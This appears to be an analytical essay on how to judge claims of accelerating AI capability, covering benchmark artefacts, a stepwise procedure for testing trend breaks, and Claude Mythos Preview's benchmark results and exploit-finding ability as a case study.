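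Detection could easily take longer in practice. Epoch AI's public frontier advanced about once every seven or eight weeks between September 2024 and June 2026, so three months bring roughly two new data points. Epoch AI also notes that a real acceleration may be gradual. If progress jumps from 14 points a year to 28, the frontier is 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. If the rate instead rises evenly to 28 over a year, the frontier is less than half a point above the trend after three months, which is too small a difference for any existing index to detect.

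### Artefacts that imitate or hide a jump

| Artefact | What it does to the trend | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing | Holding a model back creates a pause and then a jump | Use the date when training ended, if the developer discloses it |
| Changed test set | Tests with a different spread of difficulty bend the line | Recalculate with the same tests throughout |
| Shared benchmarks | Two indexes show the same bend because they contain the same tests | Find a measure with no tests in common |
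| Ceilings | A large gain looks small | Count the tests that the best model still often fails |
| Skills no test covers | A real jump leaves the scores unchanged | Look at results from outside benchmarks |

If scores are rising 14 points a year, a developer that keeps its best model private for six months and then releases it would produce a seven-point jump even though its research had not sped up. A chart that gives every release equal weight can also mislead, because it makes a period with many releases look like fast progress. Epoch AI dealt with this in one version of its study by filling in daily values between record-setting models.

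Changes in the set of benchmarks could have affected the acceleration measured in 2024. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list date from April 2024 or later, and many of them test coding, mathematics or long tasks, at which reasoning models are particularly good. Adding such tests to an index can make it rise faster even if the models' other skills improve at the old rate. WeirdML kept the same format throughout, and its scores didn't accelerate. That is consistent with this explanation, but also with the view that reinforcement learning never targeted WeirdML's conditions.

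The jump in 2024 is harder to dismiss than the faster pace since then. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI in December 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model released six days earlier, scored 135.2. Both scores come from the same edition of the index, so a change in the tests over time can't explain the gap. The evidence for the faster pace depends on comparing models from different years, which took different tests.

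### A procedure for judging a claimed jump

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the acceleration thresholds of three leading AI companies, one of which requires progress at five times the trend for at least three months. It judges a possible break by choosing a measure of progress, establishing a baseline trend and then checking whether the new model departs from it. With a few additions, the same approach works for public claims:

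1. **Name the claim.** Decide whether it concerns a step, a change of speed or a new ability, and whether it covers one company or the whole field.
2. **Fix the old trend.** Choose the period and the models before looking at the new score.
3. **Compare the score with the expected scatter.** A model above the line but inside the prediction range needs no special explanation.
4. **Check for artefacts,** especially a change in the tests and a shortage of hard ones.
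5. **Look at other measures and units.** An acceleration on one index may depend on how that index spaces its points.
6. **Look for a cause.** Each candidate cause predicts something different about later models.
7. **Wait for the next two or three frontier models,** and write down in advance what each explanation predicts for them.

Whether analysts detect a jump can depend on their baseline. If progress speeds up by 20% every year and they always compare the latest year with the one before, they will report a 1.2x speedup each time and might never declare a break, even though the pace doubles in about four years. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore recommends a fixed baseline period. But an unusual period makes a bad baseline, as the stall before the 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss showed.

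### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

In April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic claimed that its own models were improving faster than before, as measured on the AECI. It divided the slope of the recent trend by the slope of the earlier one and got between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models it used as the breakpoint.

One unusually high score can produce a range that wide. Suppose the trend is 14 points a year and the final model scores six points above it. The recent slope is 3.6 times the old one if the recent period starts two months before that model, but 1.6 times if it starts eight months before. Both figures come from the same six-point gap, so neither reliably measures speed. Anthropic's system card for its next model, Opus 4.7, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year, which is about five months ahead of the trend.

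Anthropic also had too few hard tests. It found that most of its benchmarks were below the level of Mythos Preview in difficulty, so the model's score had large error bars. It considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable choice could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

The public index, the ECI, showed no jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview and thinks it may be slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend was at 159.6 in early April, with a range of 156.7 to 164.2, so 161 was in line with the trend. Todd suggests that the AECI may contain more coding and agentic tasks than the ECI, and that Anthropic may have been catching up after lagging on the public index.

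The evidence for a jump in hacking ability was much stronger. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, in all ten attempts. Because that is the maximum score, it can't show how far the model had advanced, but Anthropic also found that the model could discover unknown flaws in real software and often turn them into working attacks. Epoch AI separately analyzed cybersecurity benchmarks and also found a major advance in developing exploits.

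Todd considered four causes for the high AECI score: luck, an unusually large increase in training compute, general agentic skills that would keep improving, and AI that had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. He thought the first two most plausible, partly because the model cost about five times as much to use and so might be about five times as large. A company can't repeat such a large increase in compute every few months, so if that was the cause, later models should drift back towards the old trend, whereas they should keep pulling away from it if AI has made research faster.

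Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It also checked early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. The interviews are the most direct evidence of what caused the gains, but Anthropic says they are also the evidence it can least support publicly.

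Results from later models make it more likely that progress at Anthropic has sped up. The AECI rose 9.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in the autumn, when the old pace would have added five or six. That fits METR's estimate that the pace of progress there has roughly doubled, and it makes luck or a one-off increase in compute a less likely explanation. It doesn't show that AI caused the jump in April, since the causes may have changed as the models improved.

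The field as a whole shows no comparable sign. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the public index in June, almost exactly on the trend, and no other model in Epoch AI's data through mid-August scored higher. The same trend reaches about 169 in early December, with 175 at the top of its range. Even if the trend has not changed, about one new frontier model in twenty should score above that range by chance. Two in a row would be much harder to explain unless progress had accelerated a second time.
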